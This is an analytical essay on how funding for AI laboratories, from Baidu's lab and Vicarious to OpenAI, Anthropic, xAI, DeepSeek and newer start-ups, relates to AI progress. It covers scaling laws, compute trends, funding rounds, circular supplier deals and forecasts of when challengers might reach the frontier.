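A company that wants a better model can look for a better design or pay for more data and computing. Hestness and colleagues wrote that better designs "often depend on unreliable epiphany", while the effect of more data and computing could be estimated in advance. A laboratory could run cheap experiments, extrapolate from the results and tell its backers roughly what a much larger budget would achieve. The managers of the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing programmes had no such forecasts.

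OpenAI published its own scaling laws for language models in 2020 and later used the method to plan a far more expensive project. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI fitted the curve L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is compute and c is the loss that remains however much compute is used. It made the prediction shortly after training began, without using any results from the run, and reported that the prediction was very accurate. Because OpenAI chose which prediction to publish, this is weaker evidence than an independent test.

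These curves support Karnofsky's unargued assumption that more money brings faster progress. But they predict only error, so a forecaster still has to judge what a model with half the error could do and whether anybody would pay for it. A company might abandon a project that is improving as predicted because the next improvement would cost more than it would earn.

### The end of Baidu's laboratory

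In February 2016 Ng told Perry that the laboratory would grow significantly (*Checking in with Andrew Ng at Baidu's Blooming Silicon Valley Research Lab*, 2016). He left Baidu in March 2017, and Coates left later that year, before the scaling paper came out in December. The laboratory then gradually lost its prominence as a separate group in AI research.

Much of the lab's expertise moved to other companies. Amodei went to Google and then OpenAI before co-founding Anthropic. Bryan Catanzaro, who worked on both Deep Speech systems, returned to the chip maker Nvidia to lead deep learning research. Sharan Narang, who was second author on the scaling paper, later worked on language models at Google and Meta. Baidu had paid for the scaling research, but the result was most useful to companies with bigger budgets, which could use it for free once it was published.

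Baidu stayed in AI, with most of the work in China. It launched a chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, and in June 2025 it let outsiders download some of the models behind the chatbot. It also runs driverless taxis. Baidu kept spending on AI, but that did not keep its Californian laboratory going, so a forecaster who treated the $300 million plan as a lasting increase in research there would have been wrong.

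### Vicarious

Dileep George, an engineer who had worked on brain-inspired software, and Scott Phoenix, an entrepreneur, founded Vicarious in 2010. By 2016 the company had reportedly raised $72 million from investors including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jeff Bezos. It took almost the opposite approach to Baidu, building assumptions from neuroscience into its software so that very few examples would be needed.

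Vicarious's main system, the Recursive Cortical Network, represented the outline of an object separately from its surface. Once it had learned the shapes of letters, it could recognize them even when they overlapped or partly hid one another. Vicarious tested it on CAPTCHAs, the distorted words that websites use to keep out automated programs. In a 2017 paper in *Science*, the company reported that the system solved about two-thirds of the puzzles from reCAPTCHA, a widely used service. In a test of reading text in photographs, it beat a leading deep-learning system while using about a three-hundredth as much training data.

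That would be a huge advantage if it carried over to other tasks. At the rate Hestness and colleagues measured for speech, 300 times the data cuts the error by more than four-fifths. But letters suit Vicarious's method unusually well, because their outlines identify them and there are only a few dozen to learn. Large technology companies could also make up for inefficient methods by buying more data and chips. Most of the field followed them, and Vicarious's method had little influence on the language models that came later.

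Karnofsky treats money for Vicarious like money for any other laboratory, although most of it went into an approach the field did not adopt. The investment was not necessarily foolish, since nobody knew in 2016 which approach would win, but anyone forecasting progress from total funding should expect some of the money to add little to the progress that eventually matters.

Vicarious turned to software for industrial robots and raised another $50 million in 2017. In April 2022 Intrinsic, Alphabet's robotics software company, bought Vicarious for a reported $100 million, and George and some of the researchers joined DeepMind. Investors had put in at least $122 million. Alphabet now owned what remained of three of the six laboratories on Karnofsky's list.

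## OpenAI

OpenAI is the last of the six laboratories on Karnofsky's list, and its funding has changed the most. Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers founded it as a non-profit in December 2015. A non-profit has no shares to sell, so OpenAI had to rely on donations. It announced that its funders had committed $1 billion, though it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of this in the next few years.

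### The pledge and the donations

Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk urged them by email to announce "a much bigger number than $100M to avoid sounding hopeless". He suggested $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. OpenAI published the email in 2024, after Musk sued the company for abandoning its original mission, and said the non-profit had raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from everyone else. The total was roughly $135 million, or 13.5% of the $1 billion pledge. OpenAI chose which emails to publish, but its tax returns support the total.

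The table gives the non-profit's finances in millions of dollars, from the returns collected in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*. Pay excludes benefits and payroll taxes.

| Year | Donations | Expenses | Pay | Pay as a share of expenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 13.8 | 11.2 | 6.7 | 59% |
| 2017 | 33.2 | 28.7 | 14.6 | 51% |
| 2018 | 49.9 | 51.5 | 13.2 | 26% |

Donors gave another $33.6 million in 2019, bringing the total over four years to $130.5 million. That includes $30 million from Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy (2017), which was not among those behind the pledge. It granted the money over three years, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Other donors gave only about $100 million.

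OpenAI reportedly spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a little over a quarter of its expenses. The share for 2018 is less clear, because Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc* itemizes only $20.7 million of that year's $51.5 million in expenses. Computing probably made up most of the remaining $30.8 million, since salaries, rent, legal fees and travel are listed separately, and it could have been as much as 60% of total expenses.

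DeepMind spent about fifteen times as much as OpenAI in both 2017 and 2018. A forecaster who assumed OpenAI would spend the $1 billion evenly over five years would have expected it to spend $200 million in 2016, about eighteen times the actual amount. Much of OpenAI's spending went on competing for staff. Sutskever alone earned $1.9 million in 2016, or 17% of its expenses.

### From non-profit to capped-profit company

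In early 2017 OpenAI's leaders tried to work out how much compute AGI might require. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, at least 35 times what they spent in 2017. OpenAI has described this conclusion but has not published the calculation, so outsiders cannot check it. The conclusion still determined the company's direction, because nobody expected donors to give that much.

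Musk accepted that the structure had to change. Notes from a September 2017 call, which OpenAI has published, record him asking how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor" and takes the legal form of a company. His lawyers later quoted the words about philanthropy in a court filing as evidence that he had insisted on a charitable purpose. OpenAI replied that they had left out the rest of the sentence. The full notes partly support both sides, because Musk was willing to set up a for-profit company but was not necessarily agreeing to the kind OpenAI became.

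The founders then fell out over control. According to a timeline from OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and to be chief executive, and the others refused. Citizen Digital's *OpenAI publishes Elon Musk’s emails. ‘We’re sad that it’s come to this’* reports that on 1 February 2018 he wrote that OpenAI's only way forward was for Tesla, his car company, to buy it. The others refused that too, and he resigned from the board three weeks later. In December he told them that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", and by then they agreed with him about the cost.

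In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a "capped-profit" company under the non-profit's control. Its first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the non-profit. The cap was high enough to attract investors who thought OpenAI would probably fail but might become enormously valuable.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, more than seven times everything the OpenAI non-profit had raised in donations. Microsoft also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, so OpenAI was likely to spend much of the money on Microsoft's computers. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' returns in October 2025, when it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The non-profit kept control and about 26% of the shares.

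In Russell's account, AI attracted money once it became good enough to sell. OpenAI, however, had almost nothing to sell in 2019. Its leaders raised money because they already believed that compute would produce progress, and two of its papers set out the evidence.

### *AI and Compute*

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez published *AI and Compute* in 2018. They estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems, either by counting the operations in the network or by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. They found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero in 2017. It doubled every 3.4 months, or grew about 11.5-fold a year. Doubling every two years, the traditional pace of improvement in computer chips, would have produced a sevenfold increase over the same period.

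Chips had improved much more slowly than this, so most of the growth had to come from using more of them for longer, which costs money. If the price of a given amount of compute halves every two years, spending on the largest run would have to rise about eightfold a year to keep up with the trend, and a run that cost $1 million would give way to one costing $36 billion five years later. Amodei and Hernandez thought the trend could last several more years, since the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware.

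The trend in training compute stopped almost at once. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took at most about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, whereas the trend implied about 500 times as much. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim, Ho and colleagues (2022) examined 123 systems and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since 2010. For the very largest models since late 2015, it had doubled about every ten months. Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of systems. AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for its time, so a trend that ends with it looks too steep.

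On the same assumption about prices, if compute doubles every six months, the cost of a $1 million run rises to about $180 million after five years. Investors could afford this and paid for it. The error in *AI and Compute* would have led a forecaster to overestimate future spending by a factor of about 200, although compute was growing much faster than chips were improving.

### What the scaling laws recommended

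*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues, 2020) measured how a language model's error changes with its size, the amount of training data and the compute used to train it. Hestness and colleagues at Baidu had already found that error falls predictably with more data. The OpenAI group trained Transformers with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

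The prediction loss followed three formulas:

| What limits the model | Loss | Fall in loss from a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters, N | (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076 | 16% |
| Tokens of training data, D | (5.4 × 10¹³ ÷ D)^0.095 | 20% |
| Compute, C | (3.1 × 10⁸ ÷ C)^0.050 | 11% |

Each formula applies when the other quantities are plentiful, and the one for compute assumes that the laboratory divides its compute optimally between a larger model and more data. C is in petaflop/s-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each). The exponent for compute is so small that halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute. But the pattern held over a very wide range, and details such as the number of layers in the network made little difference.

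Kaplan and colleagues also calculated how best to use a larger compute budget. They found that the best model size grew in proportion to compute to the power of 0.73, so a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model 5.4 times as large and train it on only 1.9 times as much data. It should also stop training well before the model has finished improving. OpenAI followed this approach with GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens.

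This advice turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) found that model size and data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. They traced part of the error to a training setting that Kaplan and colleagues had not adjusted to the length of each run, which made long training look less useful than it was. The group, at DeepMind, then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model four times as large that had used about the same compute.

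Laboratories had therefore spent two years making their models too large and training them on too little text. The scaling laws correctly predicted that more compute would help, but an inexpensive correction to the training method then let laboratories get better models from every later budget. Forecasts based on spending alone miss gains of this kind.

### Funding rounds since 2019

OpenAI has raised far more as a company than it did as a charity. The table lists separately the amounts it announced or sought, the amounts investors committed, and the amounts it is known to have received. The entries up to 2025 are based on company statements and press reports.

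| Date | Investors | Announced or sought | Committed | Known to have arrived | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–23 | Microsoft | $1bn, then about $2bn and $10bn | $13bn | $11.6bn by September 2025 | about $29bn (2023) |
| October 2024 | Thrive Capital, Microsoft, Nvidia and others | $6.6bn | $6.6bn | Round closed | $157bn |
| March 2025 | SoftBank and others | up to $40bn | $40bn | about $41bn by December 2025 | $300bn |
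| October 2025 | Buyers of employees' shares | $6.6bn | – | Nothing: employees received it | $500bn |
| March 2026 | Amazon, Nvidia, SoftBank and others | $122bn | $122bn | Not disclosed | $852bn |
| November 2026 | Coatue, T. Rowe Price, SoftBank and others | at least $30bn, later up to $20bn | Not disclosed | about $11bn by 6 November | $1.25tn |

Adding up OpenAI's reported fundraising for early 2026 can count the same money twice. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) lists $110 billion raised in February, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and $122 billion raised in March. The Rio Times' *OpenAI Reportedly Raises US$11 Billion* (2026) gives the March valuation as $852 billion, including the new money. That is exactly $730 billion plus $122 billion, so the February and March figures are for the same round, which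 had grown by $12 billion before it closed.

OpenAI struggled to raise its next funding round. In September 2026 it sought at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, but it later lowered both figures. About $11 billion had arrived by 6 November, according to anonymous sources cited in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. In early December it was still trying to raise the rest. It had also postponed its stock-market listing to the first half of 2027, according to ynet's *האוויר יצא מהבועה* (2026).

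The new valuation is 47% higher than the one in March, but $11 billion buys less than 1% of a company worth $1.25 trillion, so the price mostly reflects the views of the few investors who agreed to pay it. The weak demand could have had causes other than growing scepticism about AI's abilities. AI shares were falling at the time, and investors worried that the American midterm elections would make data centres harder to build. Anthropic had also just raised a record sum from many of the same investors. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) adds that investors complained about OpenAI's opaque finances and rapid spending.

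### Where the money goes

In 2024 OpenAI had revenue of $3.7 billion and costs of $12.48 billion, according to audited accounts described in Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. Research and development made up $7.81 billion, or 63%, of the costs. That alone was about 150 times what the whole organisation spent in 2018, so spending more than doubled each year on average. OpenAI's first budgets were much smaller than the 2015 pledge suggested, but within a decade its spending far exceeded the pledge.

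Epoch AI has estimated how OpenAI divided its computing budget of roughly $7 billion in 2024:

| Use of compute in 2024 | Approximate cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | $0.5bn | 7% |
| Experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research | $4.5bn | 64% |
| Serving users | $2bn | 29% |

The split relies partly on leaked figures, but it fits the audited accounts. If research computing cost $5 billion, that leaves $2.8 billion of the research and development budget for salaries and everything else. The $2 billion for serving users also fits within the accounts' $2.65 billion cost of revenue.

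Because the final runs were such a small share, OpenAI could have doubled them without greatly changing its total budget.

OpenAI's headline loss for 2025 is a very poor measure of its research spending. The company lost about $38.5 billion that year, more than the $34 billion it spent. Operations alone cannot produce a loss larger than spending, so at least $4.5 billion of the loss, and much more once revenue is counted, must have come from other items, such as changes in the recorded value of investors' stakes. According to ynet, OpenAI used only about $8 billion more cash that year than it took in.

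Cash use then rose sharply. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expected to use up $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. At the 2026 rate, the $11 billion from November would last about three months.

### The projected compute bill

OpenAI's long-term plans have moved just as much. The totals below cover different periods, so the last column converts them to rough yearly averages.

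| Date | Plan | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about $450bn on rented servers to 2030, according to press reports | $90bn |
| November 2025 | about $1.4tn of commitments over eight years, according to Altman | $175bn |
| February 2026 | about $600bn on compute to 2030, as OpenAI reportedly told investors | $120bn |

OpenAI's move from $1.4 trillion to $600 billion lowered the yearly average by about a third, though many news stories presented it as a cut of more than half. Even the yearly comparison is loose, because the $1.4 trillion covered data centres that other companies would build and that OpenAI might use well after 2030, while the $600 billion was a forecast of OpenAI's own bills.

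OpenAI would have to grow extremely fast to pay $120 billion a year. It expected revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to ynet. Its recent figures give little reason to trust these forecasts. Cash use in 2026 was on course to be about 80% higher than the company had predicted, which implies an earlier forecast of $25 billion. In September, Landymore reports, OpenAI told investors that its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. OpenAI says the run rate still grew by more than 70% in the third quarter.

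Researchers have used OpenAI's projections to forecast AI progress, so these revisions matter for those forecasts as well as for the company's finances. OpenAI also paused some of its training in 2026 for safety reasons, so money is not the only limit on its training.

### Stargate

Much of the planned computing is supposed to come from Stargate, a privately funded project to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. Some people thought of it as a government programme because President Trump announced it at the White House in January 2025. SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi, said they would invest $500 billion over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. They had not raised most of this money at the time.

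In practice OpenAI pays for much of the project through rent. Oracle raises money, fits out data centres with chips and rents the computing power to OpenAI over several years. One contract covers 4.5 gigawatts of capacity and is reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years, or about $60 billion a year, which is well above OpenAI's expected revenue for 2026.

Oracle announced in November 2026 that it had arranged all the financing for its OpenAI contract, according to CNA's *Oracle says OpenAI infrastructure deal is fully funded after final capital raise*. It had just raised about $10 billion by selling shares and another $10 billion by borrowing. The first campus, in Abilene, Texas, was nearly complete, and OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there. Stargate has therefore produced computing power, but Oracle's statement concerns only its own costs. Oracle still depends on rent from OpenAI,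 which depends on future customers and investors.

### Circular deals

Oracle's financing includes loans from its own suppliers, an arrangement called vendor financing. OpenAI also has circular deals like Google's with Anthropic, in which a supplier invests in its own customer. Nvidia's commitment of $30 billion in early 2026 is a good example. In a simplified version, the money moves in three steps:

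1. Nvidia pays $30 billion for shares in OpenAI.
2. OpenAI pays the $30 billion to a cloud company for computing power.
3. The cloud company spends it on Nvidia's chips.

Nvidia has its cash back, can report $30 billion in sales, and owns the shares. If the chips cost a quarter of their selling price to make, Nvidia has spent $7.5 billion making them and received shares with a nominal value of $30 billion. In reality, less of the money returns because some goes on buildings, electricity and the cloud company's profit.

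How good a deal this is for Nvidia depends on demand for the chips. If other customers would have paid $30 billion for them, Nvidia has given up $30 billion for its OpenAI shares, as any other investor would. If the chips would have gone unsold, Nvidia has given OpenAI a discount and recorded it as an investment. The deal is therefore stronger evidence of confidence in OpenAI when chips are scarce than when there is a glut.

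AMD, a rival chip maker, offered a more open discount in October 2025, when it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns the right in stages as it installs AMD's chips and AMD's share price rises. If the price rises enough, the shares could pay for a large part of the chips.

The sums announced in such deals also tend to be larger than the sums later committed. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. Nvidia later committed $30 billion. Amazon, which rents computing power to OpenAI, committed $50 billion. Together, these two suppliers accounted for about two-thirds of OpenAI's $122 billion round of March 2026.

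Circular deals can still speed up research, because OpenAI can run experiments on the chips no matter who paid for them. But they make the funding more fragile. If OpenAI's growth disappointed, its suppliers would lose sales and their shares would lose value, just when OpenAI most needed them to invest again. The November 2026 round was a better test of what outsiders believed, because it relied more on investment firms that sell OpenAI nothing. Those firms supplied much of the $11 billion, which was about a tenth of what OpenAI had raised in March.

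## Anthropic and the laboratories founded since 2021

In November 2026, while OpenAI was still looking for the rest of its funding round, Anthropic raised more than ten times the $11 billion OpenAI had collected. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had co-written *AI and Compute*, and two other founders, Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, had led the work on OpenAI's scaling laws. Karnofsky had consulted Amodei and another founder, Chris Olah, in 2016.

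Anthropic's first large backers were rich individuals with an interest in AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led a $124 million round in May 2021. Most of the next $580 million came from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022. FTX's administrators sold the stake for about $1.3 billion. From 2023 Anthropic turned to companies that could also supply computing power, starting with promises of up to $4 billion from Amazon and up to $2 billion from Google.

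The table lists the main rounds, leaving out separate investments by Amazon and Google.

| Date | Main investors | Raised | Valuation | Run rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | Jaan Tallinn | $0.124bn | Not disclosed | None |
| April 2022 | Sam Bankman-Fried | $0.58bn | Not disclosed | None |
| May 2023 | Spark Capital | $0.45bn | about $4bn (press reports) | Not disclosed |
| March 2025 | Lightspeed | $3.5bn | $61.5bn | about $1bn |
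| September 2025 | ICONIQ | $13bn | $183bn | over $5bn |
| February 2026 | GIC, Coatue | $30bn | $380bn | $14bn |
| May 2026 | Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks, Sequoia | $65bn | $965bn | over $47bn |
| November 2026 | Stock-market investors and seven suppliers | $117.6bn | about $1.5tn | about $68bn |

Anthropic's valuation rose eightfold between September 2025 and November 2026, but its revenue run rate rose even faster. The valuation was about 37 times the run rate in the September 2025 round (GIC, *Anthropic raises 13B Series F at 183B post money valuation*, 2025). It was about 27 times the run rate in the February round (Anthropic, 2026) and about 21 times in May, when another Anthropic announcement (2026) put the run rate above $47 billion. Growing sales can therefore explain the whole increase, even if investors became no more optimistic about what AI will eventually do.

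### The stock-market listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The company and its existing shareholders sold a final total of 1.127 billion shares in the offering at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion proceeds, and the existing shareholders received the rest (Nairametrics, *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option*, 2026). Seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price.

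All seven sell computing power, chips or chip-making, so their purchases have the same weakness as OpenAI's circular deals. But they supplied only 22% of the money, whereas two suppliers had provided about two-thirds of OpenAI's round in March. The listing is therefore better evidence of what outsiders believe about a leading laboratory, though still not very precise. The shares opened at $111.50, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and closed at $97.17, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). Some buyers probably wanted a quick profit, or expected index funds to buy the shares later.

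Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, estimates that they have invested about $51 billion and that their stakes were worth about $308 billion at the listing price. Anthropic has raised its commitment to spend with Google to at least $121.3 billion by 2033, and it must pay both companies whether or not it uses the computing power. Sales through the online marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. All three companies sell competing models and can see some of Anthropic's prices.

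Lenders also provide money that is not counted in the funding rounds. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* (2026) describes deals in which a specially created company borrows money to buy chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chip designer Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and in October Broadcom announced another worth $63 billion.

By the end of September, Anthropic had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Only $69.8 billion falls due within a year, about what Anthropic would earn in that time at its third-quarter pace. It also had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing. The danger comes later, if growth slows. Amodei said early in 2026 that a company that bought enough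 computing for tenfold yearly growth but grew only fivefold could go bankrupt. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, which would be about 4.7-fold over a year at the same pace.

The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, so money is not the company's only constraint.

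### The first year's money

New laboratories now raise far more money before they have built anything. The table shows what each one raised in roughly its first year and the equivalent in 2015 prices, based on US consumer prices (the 2026 rate is an estimate).

| Laboratory | Founded | First-year funding | In 2015 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2010 | $2.3m | $2.5m |
| OpenAI | 2015 | $13.8m | $14m |
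| Anthropic | 2021 | $124m | $110m |
| xAI | 2023 | at least $135m | $100m |
| Safe Superintelligence | 2024 | $3,000m* | $2,200m |
| Thinking Machines | 2025 | $2,000m | $1,500m |
| Project Prometheus | 2025 | $6,200m* | $4,600m |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 2025 | $1,100m | $780m |
| AMI Labs | 2025 | $1,030m | $730m |

*Partly or wholly from press reports that cite unnamed sources.

DeepMind's figure covers only Peter Thiel's investment, and OpenAI's is the cash it received in 2016, not the $1 billion it was pledged. Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded to apply AI to engineering and manufacturing, is the least comparable entry because Bezos supplied some of the money himself.

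In real terms, Safe Superintelligence raised about twenty times as much as Anthropic and 160 times as much as OpenAI. Founders now also give up less of their companies. Thiel got almost half of DeepMind for $2.3 million, whereas investors reportedly got about a sixth of Thinking Machines for $2 billion.

Most of these investors were backing people with a track record at an older laboratory. Ilya Sutskever had been OpenAI's chief scientist before he founded Safe Superintelligence, and Mira Murati had been its chief technology officer before she founded Thinking Machines. David Silver of Ineffable had led the work on AlphaGo, and Yann LeCun of AMI had run Facebook AI Research.

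The leaders' budgets have grown too, so a record first round does not necessarily make a new laboratory a stronger challenger. OpenAI's donations in 2016 would have covered about three weeks of DeepMind's expenses that year, and Anthropic's first round would have covered just under four weeks of DeepMind's 2021 expenses. Ineffable's $1.1 billion would cover less than five weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, based on the Tom's Hardware estimate. Safe Superintelligence started in a better position, with enough to cover about twenty weeks of OpenAI's 2024 research and development costs. These budgets do not cover exactly the same things, but comparing them is more informative than comparing the dollar totals.

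### What the newer laboratories have produced

Anthropic took about three years to reach the frontier. In March 2024, its Claude 3 Opus beat GPT-4 on most of the tests for which Anthropic published results. The company has since become a leader in both model quality and sales, so it is the best example of investment producing a new leading laboratory.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in March 2023, got there slightly faster. It raised $6 billion in May 2024 and another $6 billion that December, and said that it had built a data centre with 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. In July 2025 its model Grok 4 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index. By late October 2026, however, the company had fallen out of the top six. xAI's experience suggests that enough money and good engineers can buy a place at the frontier within about two years, but that keeping it is harder.

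xAI's finances are no longer separate. Musk merged it into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026, in a deal that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion. SpaceX then raised $75 billion on the stock market in June, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). Counting that sum as AI funding would be a mistake, since SpaceX also has rockets and satellites to pay for.

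The laboratories founded since 2024 have produced much less, according to FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*. Thinking Machines' 975-billion-parameter model, Inkling, came thirteenth on the Artificial Analysis index and would score about 25 on the current version. Reflection AI, which the former DeepMind researcher Misha Laskin co-founded in 2024, has raised about $4.6 billion. Its first model, Beam 1.0, scored 30 in October 2026, compared with 54 for the fifth-place model. Safe Superintelligence has released nothing, in line with its stated plan, and had only about 50 employees after raising about $8 billion.

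It is too early to call these laboratories failures. OpenAI was more than four years old when it released GPT-3, and Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines are still younger than Anthropic was when it released Claude 3 Opus. But their funding has not yet produced a frontier model, and forecasters should not count it as if it had.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek seems to show that a laboratory can reach the frontier with very little money. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 and funded it through High-Flyer, his Chinese hedge fund, so it had no first funding round to list in the table. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, which roughly matched leading American models on many tests. It estimated the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming a rent of $2 an hour for 2.788 million chip-hours. Meta had used eleven times as many chip-hours to train the largest version of Llama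 3.1 a few months earlier.

Much of the saving was real. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them to process each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to multiply.

But the figure leaves out most of the cost of developing the model. DeepSeek says in its technical report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. The training run used 2,048 chips for about two months, and buying them at an assumed $30,000 each would have cost $61 million.

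SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, made a much higher estimate in January 2025. It thought DeepSeek and High-Flyer had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, in servers that cost about $1.6 billion to buy and $944 million to run. Outsiders cannot check the number of chips. The total cost is also a poor measure of the cost of V3, because servers last for years and DeepSeek could use them for other models and to serve its customers.

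Denain and Wu's figures for two other Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, suggest a cost in between. If final training runs took the same share of research computing at DeepSeek as at either of those companies, the research computing behind V3 cost about $25 million to $45 million. This is a rough guess, but it is consistent with what DeepSeek says its figure omits.

V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so DeepSeek could build on methods that other laboratories had already shown to work. V3 is strong evidence that following the leaders gets cheaper quickly, but much weaker evidence that leading is cheap. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's problem was American restrictions on chip exports, not money.

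### When the challengers might catch up

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has estimated when six of the new laboratories will first have a frontier model. A laboratory that releases models qualifies when one of them ranks in the top five on a recognised index. One that releases nothing qualifies if press reports and independent experts credibly establish that it has a frontier model. The table gives FutureSearch's median forecasts, with ranges that appear to run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. The computing forecasts are in gigawatts (GW) of power.

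| Laboratory | Computing, end of 2028 | First frontier model | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | 0.29 GW | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 |
| Reflection AI | 0.12 GW | October 2031 | June 2028 to never |
| Thinking Machines | 0.9 GW | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | 0.16 GW | October 2036 | August 2029 to never |
| Discovery Loop | 0.21 GW | January 2038 | June 2029 to never |
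| AMI Labs | 0.028 GW | June 2039 | September 2030 to never |

Discovery Loop is Jeff Dean's new start-up. FutureSearch bases its forecasts on each laboratory's money, computing, hiring and releases, but explains little about how it turns these into dates. The forecasts' very wide ranges are more informative than their medians.

The definition of a frontier model also makes some of the dates late. Even Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which ranked sixth on the Artificial Analysis index in October, would not have qualified. FutureSearch acknowledges that an index of language models would miss AMI's world models, even if they worked very well.

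FutureSearch concludes that anyone who invests in these laboratories must be betting against superintelligence, because otherwise OpenAI or Anthropic would build it first. Anthropic's plans give this argument some support. Mowshowitz reads the company's share filing as a business plan based on self-improving AI, which would help whichever laboratory was already ahead.

But the conclusion does not follow for investors who back both approaches. Sequoia, which helped lead Anthropic's $65 billion round, also invested in Ineffable. So did Google and Nvidia, which both own shares in Anthropic. For them, a small stake in a different approach is insurance in case the main one stalls. An investor can also make money if a larger company buys the laboratory for its staff, as Google did with DeepMind.

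### Do more laboratories speed up progress?

New laboratories can speed up progress by attracting money that existing ones would not have received. Amazon and Google had good reason to fund Anthropic in 2023, because their competitor Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, much of that money might have gone to something other than frontier research. New laboratories also try ideas that the leaders neglect. Silver wants systems to learn mainly from their own experience instead of from human writing, and a single dominant laboratory might not pay for that on the same scale.

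The new laboratories can also slow progress by competing for the same researchers and chips. Anthropic says in its filing that its customers want more computing power than it can get. While chips are scarce, one laboratory's order leaves fewer for the others. Laboratories that keep their results secret also repeat each other's experiments.

Dividing the field's chips equally between two laboratories would noticeably delay the largest training runs, although each laboratory could still build a good model. By a rough estimate from OpenAI's first scaling law, a model trained with half the compute would have a prediction loss only about 3.5% higher. But if the compute used for the largest models doubles every ten months, as Sevilla and colleagues found, each laboratory would reach a given level of compute ten months later than a single laboratory with all the chips.

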